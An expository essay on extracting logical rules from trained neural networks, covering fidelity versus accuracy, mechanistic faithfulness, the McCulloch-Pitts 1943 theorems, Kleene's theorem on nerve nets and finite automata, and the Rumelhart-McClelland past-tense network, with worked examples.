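# Can rules describe what trained neural networks do? The McCulloch-Pitts view of computation and the limits of rule extraction

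## What is a rule, and what does it mean to extract one from a network?

Rule extraction is a line of machine learning research that derives explicit rules from a trained artificial neural network, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, the output is this". The link between networks and rules is older than the field, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that idealised nerve nets can be described exactly in logic. Many people have since held the classical view that computation, and sometimes thought itself, is the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Networks that learn from data test this view because nobody writes their rules, so anyone who wants rules has to look for them after training.

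Researchers have been trying to extract rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces this work to a routine that Gallant published in 1988, which extracted simple logical rules from a small network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival. Across this literature, it is easy to confuse three questions, even though a yes to one does not settle the others: whether an exact rule description of a network exists, whether it is short enough for a person to understand, and whether it describes what goes on inside the network.

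### Units, layers and training

A neural network consists of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. In symbols, unit *i* with inputs *x*ₖ computes

net*ᵢ* = Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ *x*ₖ + *θ*ᵢ, and then outputs *x*ᵢ = *σ*(net*ᵢ*),

where the *w*ᵢₖ are the weights, *θ*ᵢ is the bias and *σ* is the fixed function. In the oldest designs *σ* is a threshold: the unit outputs 1 if the total is large enough and 0 otherwise. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive total through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Units stand in layers. The first layer holds the input, each later layer takes its numbers from the one before, and the last gives the answer. The layers in between are the hidden layers.

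Training sets the weights. A lecture from Pomona College gives the example of a single unit with weights 1, −1, 1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the unit outputs 0. The right answer was 1, so the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights and the threshold to favour that answer. It leaves the third weight alone, because an input of 0 meant that weight had no effect. The procedure then moves to the next example, and repeats this many times. Networks with hidden layers need a more elaborate procedure, backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it.

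Neither a person nor any part of the program writes down a condition at any point in this process. Each step changes some numbers because the last answer was off, and the result is a long list of numbers that happen to work. Sometimes one can still read the list unit by unit, taking each hidden unit to stand for a condition such as "the applicant has debts". But when a network spreads its information over many units at once, individual hidden units typically do not correspond to clear logical entities, as Thrun pointed out in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. The problem grows with the size of the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies of its Claude models as encoded in billions of computations for every word, and as inscrutable to the developers.

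### What counts as a rule

A rule here is a statement that whenever an input meets a given condition, the output has a given property. El Mekkaoui and colleagues give a simple example for a network with yes-or-no inputs: if *x*₁ is true, *x*₂ is false and *x*₅ is true, then the class is *o*₁. Rules are useful largely because they leave out inputs that don't affect the result when the condition is met. This one leaves out *x*₃ and *x*₄, so they can take any value without changing the class.

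Thrun's example comes from a robot arm with five joints. The network took the joint angles as input and computed where the tip of the arm would be. Some positions were unsafe because the arm would hit the table. One extracted rule was that if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°, the configuration is safe. The rule sets only two of the ten possible limits (a lower and an upper bound for each joint) and covers 17.1% of all possible configurations.

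Because the definition includes the word "whenever", a single input that meets the condition but gets a different output refutes the rule, however many others agree with it. Thrun therefore accepted a rule only after a proof that no input in the stated region could fall into the opposite class. Most extraction methods check only a sample of inputs. Thrun's proof also applies only to the network. If the network had learned the arm's geometry incorrectly, the rule would still be true of the network, but the arm would hit the table.

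### Fitting a rule, running on it, looking it up

If a rule is true of a network in this sense, saying that the network "follows" the rule can mean at least three things.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished behavior that *fits* a rule from behavior *guided* by one. He imagined two different grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, because a rule fits behavior if it describes it truly, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. Each grammar guides only the boys who learned from it, because guiding requires the rule to be a cause of the behavior, and Quine reserved the term for people who know the rule and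 can state it. Native English speakers fit both grammars but, apart from a little schoolwork, are guided by neither.

Noam Chomsky and other linguists held that native speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind even though they cannot state it. Quine was suspicious of this claim. He asked what the evidence for it could be, since two grammars that allow the same sentences will never disagree about whether a sentence is acceptable. He did not rule it out, but he wanted some further observable difference, perhaps in which transformations or inferences speakers would accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered Quine adequately, but King disagrees.

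The middle ground is easier to defend for machines. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, distinguished rules that describe a device from rules that govern it. A descriptive rule gives the device's output for each possible input, whatever causes that output, while a governing rule is part of the cause. Aizawa then separated governing rules from explicit ones, which the device holds as data. For example, if a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) has only numbers on its tape, its instructions govern every move it makes but are not among the data it reads.

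So there are three claims to keep apart: the behaviour fits the rule, the causal process implements the rule, or the system stores the rule and consults it. Two ReLU units are enough to show the difference. Give the first unit a number *x*, give the second −*x*, and add their outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this little network because it computes the absolute value exactly:

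|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

With 3 as input, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0; with −3, the outputs are swapped. The rule "leave positive numbers alone and flip the sign of negative ones" fits the network for every number, and so does "square the number, then take the positive square root". Only the first matches how the network gets its answer, because nothing in the network squares anything. The network stores neither rule. Quine's worry about evidence applies in full as long as one looks only at inputs and outputs, but a researcher can also read the network's weights, which wasn't possible with the Danish schoolboys.

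### Fidelity and accuracy

Researchers need some way to score the rules they extract. The standard criteria go back to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), and the two that cause the most confusion are fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer. Zhou writes *f*_R for the rules, *f*_N for the network and *h* for the correct answers, which gives

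fidelity = 1 − Prob[*f*_R(*x*) ≠ *f*_N(*x*)],

accuracy = 1 − Prob[*f*_R(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)].

Suppose a bank's network handles ten loan applications, and the bank later learns which applicants could have repaid. Someone proposes two rule lists. List A approves an application if income is high and refuses it otherwise. List B approves an application if debts are low and refuses it otherwise.

| Applications | Income | Debts | Network | Correct answer | List A | List B |
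|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | high | low | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 4–5 | high | high | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |
| 6–7 | low | low | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
| 8–9 | low | high | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 10 | low, with a guarantor | high | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |

List A matches the network on nine applications out of ten but is correct on only five, so its fidelity is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. List B has 50% fidelity and 90% accuracy. B is a far better guide to lending, but it describes this network poorly because it doesn't show that the network is turning away people with low incomes who would have repaid.

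The conflict would remain even with better rules. Adding a clause about guarantors to list A raises its fidelity to 100%, but its accuracy is limited to 60%, the same as the network's. With the same clause, list B is always correct but has a fidelity of 60%. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Wherever the network is wrong, a rule can match the network or the truth, but not both, so the sum of fidelity and accuracy can't exceed 1 plus the network's accuracy, or 1.6 for this bank.

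Zhou's solution is to choose the measure according to what the rules are for. Someone who is using the network only as a means to a good, readable classifier should care about accuracy and ignore fidelity. If the aim is to understand the network, fidelity matters instead, and rules that outperform the network are even a reason for caution, because they don't reproduce all its mistakes. Bewley agrees in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, and sees no coherent compromise between the two aims. That seems right, so fidelity is the relevant measure of whether rules can describe what a trained network does.

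But fidelity depends on which inputs are tested. Bewley discusses decision trees (branching lists of yes-or-no questions) that imitate controllers for driving a car. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Part of the problem in such settings is that an imitation, once driving, drifts into situations the original controller rarely met, where a high test score doesn't guarantee fidelity.

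### Comprehensibility

A rule list could have perfect fidelity and still be useless to a reader, so the 1995 criteria include comprehensibility. (They also include consistency, the degree to which rules from different training runs classify new cases alike.) The usual measure of comprehensibility is size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, describes rules extracted from support vector machines, another kind of learned classifier that is hard to read. The machines sorted business news articles by the words in them. Seven rules with 17 conditions in total were enough to recognise an author, and they mentioned only nine of the 200 available words. For recognising a topic, one rule alone had eleven conditions, all of them upper limits on the frequency of word stems such as "oil", "jordan" and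 "hous". A person can easily check that rule against an article, but it is much harder to say what the rule means. The size of a rule set is therefore a rough measure of how easy it is to understand. Diederich adds that the same content can be written as a few long rules or many short ones, and that the better choice depends on what the user wants to know.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

None of these scores measures whether a network implements a rule or only behaves in a way that fits it. For that, researchers who study the insides of networks use a further notion, mechanistic faithfulness, which is the degree to which the steps in a description correspond to the network's own causal steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction between "behavioural" faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, and "explanatory"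 faithfulness, which also requires matching steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adds that matching the steps first requires a way of dividing the network into meaningful components.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses arrest prediction to show how rules that reproduce a model's predictions can misrepresent how it makes them. In the data, age and criminal history correlate with race. A rule list that imitates the model could therefore include a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black, and the list could reproduce the model's predictions well even if the model used other features. Anyone who read the list as an account of the model's workings would then wrongly conclude that the model used race.

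The same paper holds that an explanation completely faithful to the model's computation would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. If "faithful" means giving the same outputs, this is true for practical purposes, because the rules could replace the network. But we still couldn't tell from the rules how the network computed those outputs, just as we can't tell from the rule about squares and square roots how the two ReLU units compute theirs.

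Olah found a case where the gap arose without being designed in. The experiment used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own units active. Trained on a layer that computes absolute values, the transcoder recovered almost exactly the pairs of units described above. When Olah changed the training data so that one input made up 5% of it, the transcoder also developed a unit that responded to that input and produced the right answer for it, although the original layer did not treat that input specially. Such an imitation can seem accurate on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar data. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and it concerns a toy network, but it shows that the problem can arise without exotic conditions.

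### Two ways to extract rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also sorted extraction methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. A decompositional method turns the weights and bias of each hidden and output unit into a local rule, then combines the local rules into rules that relate the network's inputs to its outputs. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs. It typically feeds the network many inputs, records the outputs, and uses a second learning program to find rules that reproduce them. The survey has a third, "eclectic" category for mixtures of the two.

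The extraction method limits what the rules can show. A pedagogical method uses only the network's answers, so on its own it can establish only that a rule fits them. Quine's grammarian is in the same position. A decompositional method examines the causal process, so its rules have a better claim to describe it. That claim depends on the assumption, stated by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, that each unit's activity takes discrete values after training, such as on and off. If a unit's activity varies smoothly, an on-or-off rule for it is an approximation, and the errors can add up as the method combines one layer's rules with the next layer's.

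## What did McCulloch and Pitts prove about nets and logic?

Translating a network into rules unit by unit works without error if every unit is either fully on or fully off. McCulloch and Pitts defined the units this way in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, wanted to explain the mind in terms of neurons. Pitts had studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, according to *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004). For nets without loops, they proved that a logical formula describes what each unit does, and that one can build a net for any formula of a certain kind. Their theory of nets with loops was much less clear, and Kleene's *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951) gave the first usable version.

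### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts began with five assumptions about neurons:

1. A neuron either fires or does not fire.
2. To make a neuron fire, a fixed number of its synapses (the junctions where other neurons act on it) must be active within a very short window. This number does not depend on what the neuron did before or on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
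4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The structure of the net does not change.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that these were simplifications. In their summary of the physiology, they describe how a neuron cannot fire for a moment after an impulse and then recovers, sometimes becoming more excitable than normal, so its threshold isn't really fixed. They also accepted that learning alters real nets.

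Piccinini considers the third assumption crucial because it synchronizes all the neurons. Pitts belonged to the biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky's group in Chicago, which had been describing nerve activity with differential equations for the frequency of impulses. If everything happens in steps of equal length, and each step affects only the next one, it is simpler to list the neurons that fire at each step.

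*N*ᵢ(*t*) stands for the statement "neuron *i* fires at time *t*". Because of the all-or-none law, this statement is either true or false. Because of the uniform delay, its truth depends only on which such statements were true at time *t* − 1. The neuron's synapses and threshold therefore define a logical function, which takes truth values at one step and gives a truth value at the next.

This may not capture the signals that matter in a brain. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* points to firing rates, which are graded even though each impulse is all-or-none. Trained networks with graded units raise the same difficulty.

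### One unit as a formula

One neuron can have several synapses on another, which gives it more influence, much as a larger weight does in a modern network. In modern notation, equation (1) of the 1943 paper is

*N*ᵢ(*t*) ⇔ [⋀ⱼ ¬*N*ⱼ(*t* − 1)] ∧ [⋁ₐ ⋀ₛ *N*ₛ(*t* − 1)].

The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and the large versions of ∧ and ∨ join a list of statements. In the left bracket, *j* runs over the neurons that inhibit neuron *i*, all of which must have been silent. In the right bracket, *a* runs over every group of excitatory neurons whose synapses on neuron *i* together exceed its threshold *θ*ᵢ, and *s* runs over the members of the group. Every neuron in at least one such group must have fired.

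Suppose a unit has four excitatory inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, with 3, 2, 2 and 1 synapses, and needs at least 4 active synapses to fire. (McCulloch and Pitts required the count to exceed the threshold, so *θ* is 3 here. Kleene wrote "at least" instead, which would make it 4.) No input is enough alone. *x*₁ reaches 5 with *x*₂ or *x*₃ and 4 with *x*₄, while *x*₂ and *x*₃ reach 4 together. The two remaining pairs reach only 3. Equation (1) also lists the four groups of three inputs and the group of all four, but each of these contains a pair that is already sufficient, so we can drop them. The unit fires exactly when, one step earlier,

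*x*₁*x*₂ ∨ *x*₁*x*₃ ∨ *x*₁*x*₄ ∨ *x*₂*x*₃

was true, where two letters side by side mean "and". Logicians call a formula of this shape a disjunctive normal form, or DNF: a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of simple conditions. This one agrees with the unit on all 16 combinations of inputs, so its fidelity is 100%. It is also easy to put into words. The first input needs any one partner, and without it the second and third must fire together.

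In a modern network, an inhibitory input has no absolute veto. A negative weight only lowers the total, and other inputs can make up for it. McCulloch and Pitts called this "relative" inhibition and treated it as a rise in the threshold. One of their examples is a unit that either of two inputs can normally fire, but that needs both when an inhibitory input *x*₁ is active:

¬*x*₁(*x*₂ ∨ *x*₃) ∨ *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

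McCulloch and Pitts proved in Theorem IV that relative and absolute inhibition are equivalent. For any net that uses one kind of inhibition, some net that uses the other can do the same thing, though perhaps with a longer delay.

### From nets to formulas and back

Equation (1) relates a unit to the units that feed it. Theorem I extends this description to any whole net without loops. The derivation starts with the formula for an output unit and replaces each inner unit in it with that unit's own formula, shifted back one step in time. Because the net has no loops, these replacements eventually end, leaving a formula about the inputs alone at various earlier times. This is in effect a decompositional method of rule extraction, and errors don't build up because each local rule is exact.

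Theorem II goes in the opposite direction, from formulas to nets. McCulloch and Pitts considered formulas built from statements about the inputs with four operations: "one step earlier", "or", "and", and "and not". They drew a small net for each operation. If every unit needs two active synapses to fire, a unit with one synapse from each of two inputs computes "and", and a unit with two synapses from each computes "or". For any formula of this kind, connecting these small nets gives a larger net that computes it, after a fixed delay for the signals to pass through. Engineers now call the small nets logic gates. John von Neumann used the technique in 1945 to describe the design of a digital computer, though Piccinini notes that neurophysiologists largely ignored the theory.

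The list of operations includes "and not" but no plain "not". By Theorem III, a formula in ordinary logical connectives has a net if and only if the formula is false when all its inputs are false. "Exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂" meets this condition. "Not *x*₁" fails it, and so does "if *x*₁ then *x*₂", which logicians count as true when both parts are false. The condition is necessary because a unit fires only when other units excite it, so no unit can start firing in a net where all units are silent.

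Kleene pointed out that an input the environment keeps permanently active is enough to get around this limit. A unit excited by that input and inhibited by *x*₁ computes "not *x*₁". The bias in a modern unit plays the same role, because adding a constant to the total is equivalent to having an input that is always on.

Without such a device, a net that has just started can respond as if it had been through a long silence. Kleene illustrated this with an imaginary order from the "Tuvian Navy" for robots that leave a ship once they have smelled no rat for three hours and then see land. The engineers install the robots in the harbour and connect the batteries, and three moments later all the robots jump overboard.

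### A worked net: the heat illusion

McCulloch and Pitts tried their method on a known illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat; if it stays longer, the person feels only cold. They assigned neuron 1 to the heat receptor, neuron 2 to the cold receptor, and neurons 3 and 4 to the sensations of heat and cold. They then wrote down the behaviour they wanted:

*N*₃(*t*) ⇔ *N*₁(*t* − 1) ∨ [*N*₂(*t* − 3) ∧ ¬*N*₂(*t* − 2)],

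*N*₄(*t*) ⇔ *N*₂(*t* − 2) ∧ *N*₂(*t* − 1).

The sensation of heat follows either a signal from the heat receptor or a cold signal that stops at the next step, and the sensation of cold follows two cold signals in a row. Both formulas are false when no receptor fires, so by Theorem III a net exists that computes them.

The net needs two extra neurons. Neuron *a* repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. Neuron *b* fires when the cold has stopped, meaning that *a* has just fired and the cold receptor has not. Neuron 3 takes its input from *b* and the heat receptor, and neuron 4 fires when *a* and the cold receptor fire together. The table traces a one-step touch and a three-step touch through the net.

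| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short touch:** cold receptor | fires | | | | | |
| Sensation of cold | | | | | | |
| Sensation of heat | | | | fires | | |
| **Longer touch:** cold receptor | fires | fires | fires | | | |
| Sensation of cold | | | fires | fires | | |
| Sensation of heat | | | | | | fires |

In the last row, the heat neuron fires once after the longer touch, although the person is supposed to feel only cold. McCulloch and Pitts did not comment on this, but it follows from their formula, which depends on the cold receptor's state at only two moments. At those moments, the end of a long touch is the same as the end of a short one. Requiring the cold receptor to have been silent at *t* − 4 as well would remove the false heat, and by Theorem III the corrected formula also has a net. An exact rule is useful because people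 can use it to work out what the net does in cases its designers did not have in mind.

The formula for *N*₃ is true of the net on every possible input, but it leaves out neurons *a* and *b*, which disappeared when we substituted one formula into another. To describe the net's own steps, we would need to keep the separate formula for each neuron. Theorem I therefore gives us both a list of unit formulas that is mechanistically faithful and a combined formula that is guaranteed only to match the net's outputs.

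### Learning as a loop

Assumption 5 excludes learning, so McCulloch and Pitts had to show that their logic still applied to nets that learn. They considered a simple kind of change, in which a synapse has no effect until the neurons on both sides of it are active at the same time, and works permanently after that. They proved in Theorem VII that a net with such alterable synapses has an equivalent net with fixed synapses and loops.

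In their example, neuron 2 can always fire neuron 3, while neuron 1 can do so only after it has been active together with neuron 2:

*N*₃(*t*) ⇔ *N*₂(*t* − 1) ∨ [*N*₁(*t* − 1) ∧ ∃*x* ≤ *t* − 1 (*N*₁(*x*) ∧ *N*₂(*x*))].

The sign ∃ means "there is". The formula describes a simple form of conditioning, in which a bell comes to have the effect of food after the two have occurred together. The fixed net does this with an extra neuron that has a synapse on itself. When neurons 1 and 2 fire together, they trigger the extra neuron, which re-excites itself at every later step. Its activity then combines with that of neuron 1 to fire neuron 3. The signal circulating in this loop replaces the altered synapse, so the wiring stays the same.

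McCulloch and Pitts did not believe brains learn this way, and in the founding paper on logical descriptions of nets they warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They took learning to be a lasting change that survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, which is hard to reconcile with a signal that must never stop circulating. They claimed only that the logical relations among firings remain the same however learning works. In the terms of the previous section, the looped net fits the behaviour of the learning net but does not share its mechanism.

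Theorem VII matters less for networks trained by backpropagation than one might expect, because rule extraction starts after training, when the weights are fixed and assumption 5 holds. The obstacles to applying Theorem I to such a network are the graded output of its units and how long an exact formula may be.

### Many nets for one formula

McCulloch and Pitts remarked that an indefinite number of differently wired nets correspond to any formula of their kind. In the heat illusion, for example, adding another pair of relay neurons would change only the wiring and the delay. Kleene gives an example in which the general construction uses a separate unit for each of 40 firing patterns, although a formula with two alternatives describes the same event and leads to a much smaller net.

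Behaviour therefore does not determine the net. McCulloch and Pitts applied this conclusion to psychiatry, arguing that what a patient does is compatible with many possible nets, only one of which is real. Quine raised a similar point about grammars 27 years later. Their point applies equally to pedagogical rule extraction.

If we know the net and its current state, including the inputs, we can compute the next state, but we usually can't work out what came before. The heat neuron may fire because of the heat receptor or a short touch of cold. Its formula joins these two cases with "or", so we can't tell from the firing alone which one occurred.

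### What the paper did not prove

McCulloch and Pitts did not prove that their nets can compute anything a Turing machine can, though many later accounts credit them with such a proof. Piccinini quotes one example, from a 2000 article by Koch and Segev, and replies that McCulloch and Pitts proved no result about what their nets compute and expected nets on their own to be weaker than Turing machines. They discussed the matter in only one paragraph of their paper, where they remarked that a net with a tape, scanners to read it and the means to operate it can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine, while a net with loops but no tape can compute only some of them. They called this "easily shown" but gave no proof. Arbib, in *Comments on A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, refers readers to his own 1961 paper for the full argument. McCulloch helped to spread the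 error. In a 1948 letter cited by Piccinini, he wrote that the paper had shown that such nets can compute any computable number.

The title is misleading too. To a logician, a calculus has a grammar, which determines what counts as a formula, and a deductive system, which determines what one can derive from what. Frederic Fitch, a Yale logician, observed in a review that the paper does not quite present a logical calculus in this sense. Piccinini explains that it has a grammar but no deductive system.

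This point about the title affects how far the theorems can support the classical view. Someone who works in a deductive system manipulates formulas according to rules, but a McCulloch-Pitts net has no formulas in it. Its neurons fire, and we use formulas to describe the firing. In Aizawa's terms, equation (1) is a governing rule, since the synapses and the threshold physically carry it out, but it is not an explicit one, since the net contains no copy of it.

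McCulloch wanted a stronger conclusion. Since the 1920s he had been looking for atoms of thought, which he called "psychons", and in the 1943 paper he and Pitts identified them with the firings of single neurons. On this reading, each firing is a proposition about what caused it, and a net that passes on signals is drawing inferences. Piccinini doubts that the mathematics could justify this step, and his criticism seems right. The theorems show that the relations among firings have the same form as relations among propositions, but many other things have that form, including the switches in a lighting circuit, and we don't usually suppose that the switches mean anything.

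The part of the paper on nets with loops has more ordinary problems. Arbib calls it incomplete, hard to read and full of errors. McCulloch himself blamed the notation, which he and Pitts had taken from Carnap, and likened using it to doing "long division with Roman numerals". Kleene found an apparent counterexample to one of the formulas. It was a net whose output depends on whether two particular neurons were both firing at the start, while the formula appeared to allow for only one. He gave up trying to decipher that part and started afresh.

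### Kleene's theorem

Kleene wrote up his results in a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and they appeared in a book in 1956. He asked which kinds of input history a net can detect, meaning that a chosen unit fires when the history is of that kind and stays silent otherwise. Without loops, a net's response can depend only on inputs from a fixed number of past steps, a limit that loops remove. For a net without loops to carry a childhood lesson into old age, it would need a chain of more than a trillion neurons, each passing the signal to the next.

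The simplest case has one input neuron *N* and one inner neuron *M*, which fires if either *N* or *M* itself fired a step earlier. Start with *M* silent. It stays silent until *N* fires for the first time, and from the next step on it fires for ever. The firing of *M* therefore means that *N* has fired at some time in the past, however long ago. We can write the whole net as a table:

| State of *M* now | Next state if *N* is silent | Next state if *N* fires |
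|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | Firing |
| Firing | Firing | Firing |

This table defines a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols and changes state according to a fixed table. Here it reads one symbol per step, 0 if *N* is silent and 1 if *N* fires. On the string 00100, the automaton stays in the silent state for two symbols, moves to the firing state at the third and remains there. Any McCulloch-Pitts net is also a finite automaton. A net with *m* inner neurons has 2ᵐ possible states, one for each pattern of firing and silence. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, list the nerve nets of 1943 among the first versions of the idea.

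Each unit has a set of all the strings after which it fires. Kleene showed that these sets are exactly the ones we can build from finite sets of strings with three operations: combining two sets, joining a string from one set to the end of a string from another, and joining any number of strings from the same set. He called them "regular events", and they are now called regular languages. The language of the small automaton above is written (0|1)\*1(0|1)\*, which means any string of 0s and 1s, then a 1, then any string of 0s and 1s. The vertical bar means "or", and the star means "repeated zero or more times".

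For one half of the proof, Kleene turned a description into a net by building nets for its parts and joining them. For "either", the two nets share an output neuron. For "one after the other", the net for the later part needs the output of the net for the earlier part as an input before it can respond. For repetition, a net's output feeds back to its own start. The finished net gives its answer two steps late, and some descriptions require one neuron to be firing at the start.

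Kleene derived a description from a net by considering all the routes by which an automaton can pass from one state to another. He picked a state and cut each route wherever it visits that state. The pieces between the cuts don't pass through that state, so describing them is a problem with one state fewer, and repeating the argument reduces every route to single steps. The method always produces an exact description, but the result can be too complicated to read easily. Kleene reported working through simple examples in which very complicated expressions stood for events that had a simple description.

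The second half of the proof relies only on neurons having finitely many states and updating in steps. Kleene himself concluded that McCulloch-Pitts neurons can produce any behaviour that any other digital automaton can. The theorem also covers nets that learn by switching synapses on. A neuron with *r* alterable synapses has 2ʳ⁺¹ states instead of 2, because its state includes which synapses have become active. The existence of a rule description is less remarkable than it looked in 1943, because every finite, discrete device has one, whether or not it does anything we would call reasoning.

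Kleene also gave an example of something no such net can do, which is to indicate whether an input neuron has so far fired at exactly the square-numbered times (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). The gaps between squares keep growing, so eventually one is longer than the number of states in the net. The input is constant during a gap, so each state determines the next, and the net must return to a state it has already been in during that gap and then repeat the same cycle. If the next firing fails to come, the net stays in the cycle and continues to indicate that the firings have matched the squares.

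A Turing machine could do this task by counting on its tape, which has no fixed limit. The example therefore proves what McCulloch and Pitts had only asserted, that nets without a tape cannot compute everything a Turing machine can. Rabin and Scott doubted that this difference matters much. They argued that few of the functions that need the full power of a Turing machine come up in practice, and that a machine with finitely many states seems a better approximation to a physical one.

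## Do learned networks follow rules, or only behave as if they did?

Kleene's theorem guarantees an exact rule description for any network with finitely many states, so the existence of one doesn't settle whether a network that learned from examples follows rules in any stronger sense. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have argued about this question since 1986, and much of the debate has been about the past tense of English verbs. Speakers extend the regular pattern to verbs they have never heard, so an invented verb *rick* becomes *ricked*. But about 180 irregular verbs, such as *go* and *sing*, break the pattern.

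### The past-tense network

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland challenged what they called the "explicit inaccessible rule" view, which holds that the mind stores the rules of grammar as propositions. Speakers cannot put these rules into words because only the language system has access to them. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that a mechanism can behave lawfully without containing any statement of the law. They compared it to a honeycomb, where balls of wax pressing against each other produce a regular structure without containing the rule that describes it.

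Their evidence was a network that learned to turn the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense. The network could not take in a sequence, so they represented each word as an unordered set of triples, each made up of a sound and its two neighbours. The word *cat* becomes #ka, kat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word. A unit for every possible triple would have required about two billion connections, so they described each sound by a few phonetic features and gave each unit a triple of features instead. One unit, for example, turned on for any word with a vowel between two consonants of the type that includes *k* and *m*. They also switched on many units whose features almost matched the word, so that similar words would share more units and what the network learned from one verb would apply to others.

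The result was a network with 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. Each of the 211,600 possible connections between input and output had its own weight. An output unit *i* added up the weights from the active inputs to get net*ᵢ*, and came on with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(net*ᵢ* − *θ*ᵢ)/*T*)),

where *θ*ᵢ is the unit's threshold and *T* controls the amount of chance. After each error, training adjusted the weights and thresholds in the same way as for a single threshold unit, in steps of 1. As *T* approaches zero, the element of chance disappears and each output unit becomes a threshold unit, with an exact logical formula like those of McCulloch and Pitts.

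### A rule and an exception in the same weights

Rumelhart and McClelland used a smaller network, with eight inputs and eight outputs, to explain how such a network handles regular and irregular verbs together. Every input pattern has one active unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. All 18 possible patterns follow the rule except 1-4-7, which stays the same.

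They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and it then got each output unit right close to 90% of the time. Next they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds, it was applying the rule to the exception. It needed hundreds more rounds to handle both reliably. Children go through a similar sequence, saying *came*, then *comed*, and eventually *came* again.

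A simplified set of weights shows how one unit can handle both. Suppose output unit 7 comes on when its total is above zero, and has these weights:

| Input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to output 7 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | +3 |

The pattern 2-5-8 gives −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, so the unit comes on, as the rule requires. The pattern 1-5-7 gives 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so it stays off. But 1-4-7 gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the unit comes on for the exception. On all 18 patterns it agrees with the formula

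*x*₈ ∨ *x*₁*x*₄*x*₇.

The formula's first alternative is the rule and its second is the exception. The network doesn't store the two separately. The weights from inputs 1 and 4 make the exception possible, but they also add to the total for every regular pattern that contains 1 or 4. This is what Rumelhart and McClelland meant when they denied that their network stored either a list of verbs or a separate rule.

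### What it did with new verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland used 506 verbs for the full network. They first trained it ten times on the ten most frequent verbs, eight of which were irregular. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and trained it 190 times on all 420. Its performance on the early irregular verbs dropped when they added the new verbs, then recovered. By the end, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

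Rumelhart and McClelland kept back the remaining 86 verbs, the least frequent, as a test. For each verb, the network gave candidate answers with different strengths, and they counted any above 0.2. Of the 72 regular verbs in the test, 48 had the correct form as the only answer and 12 had it among several. Six had only wrong answers, and six had no answer strong enough to count. The network never used the wrong one of the three regular endings, which are pronounced *t* in *walked*, *d* in *jogged* and *id* in *patted*. For some of the 14 irregular verbs, it produced the irregular form, such as *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*, but it also produced *weeped* and *clinged*.

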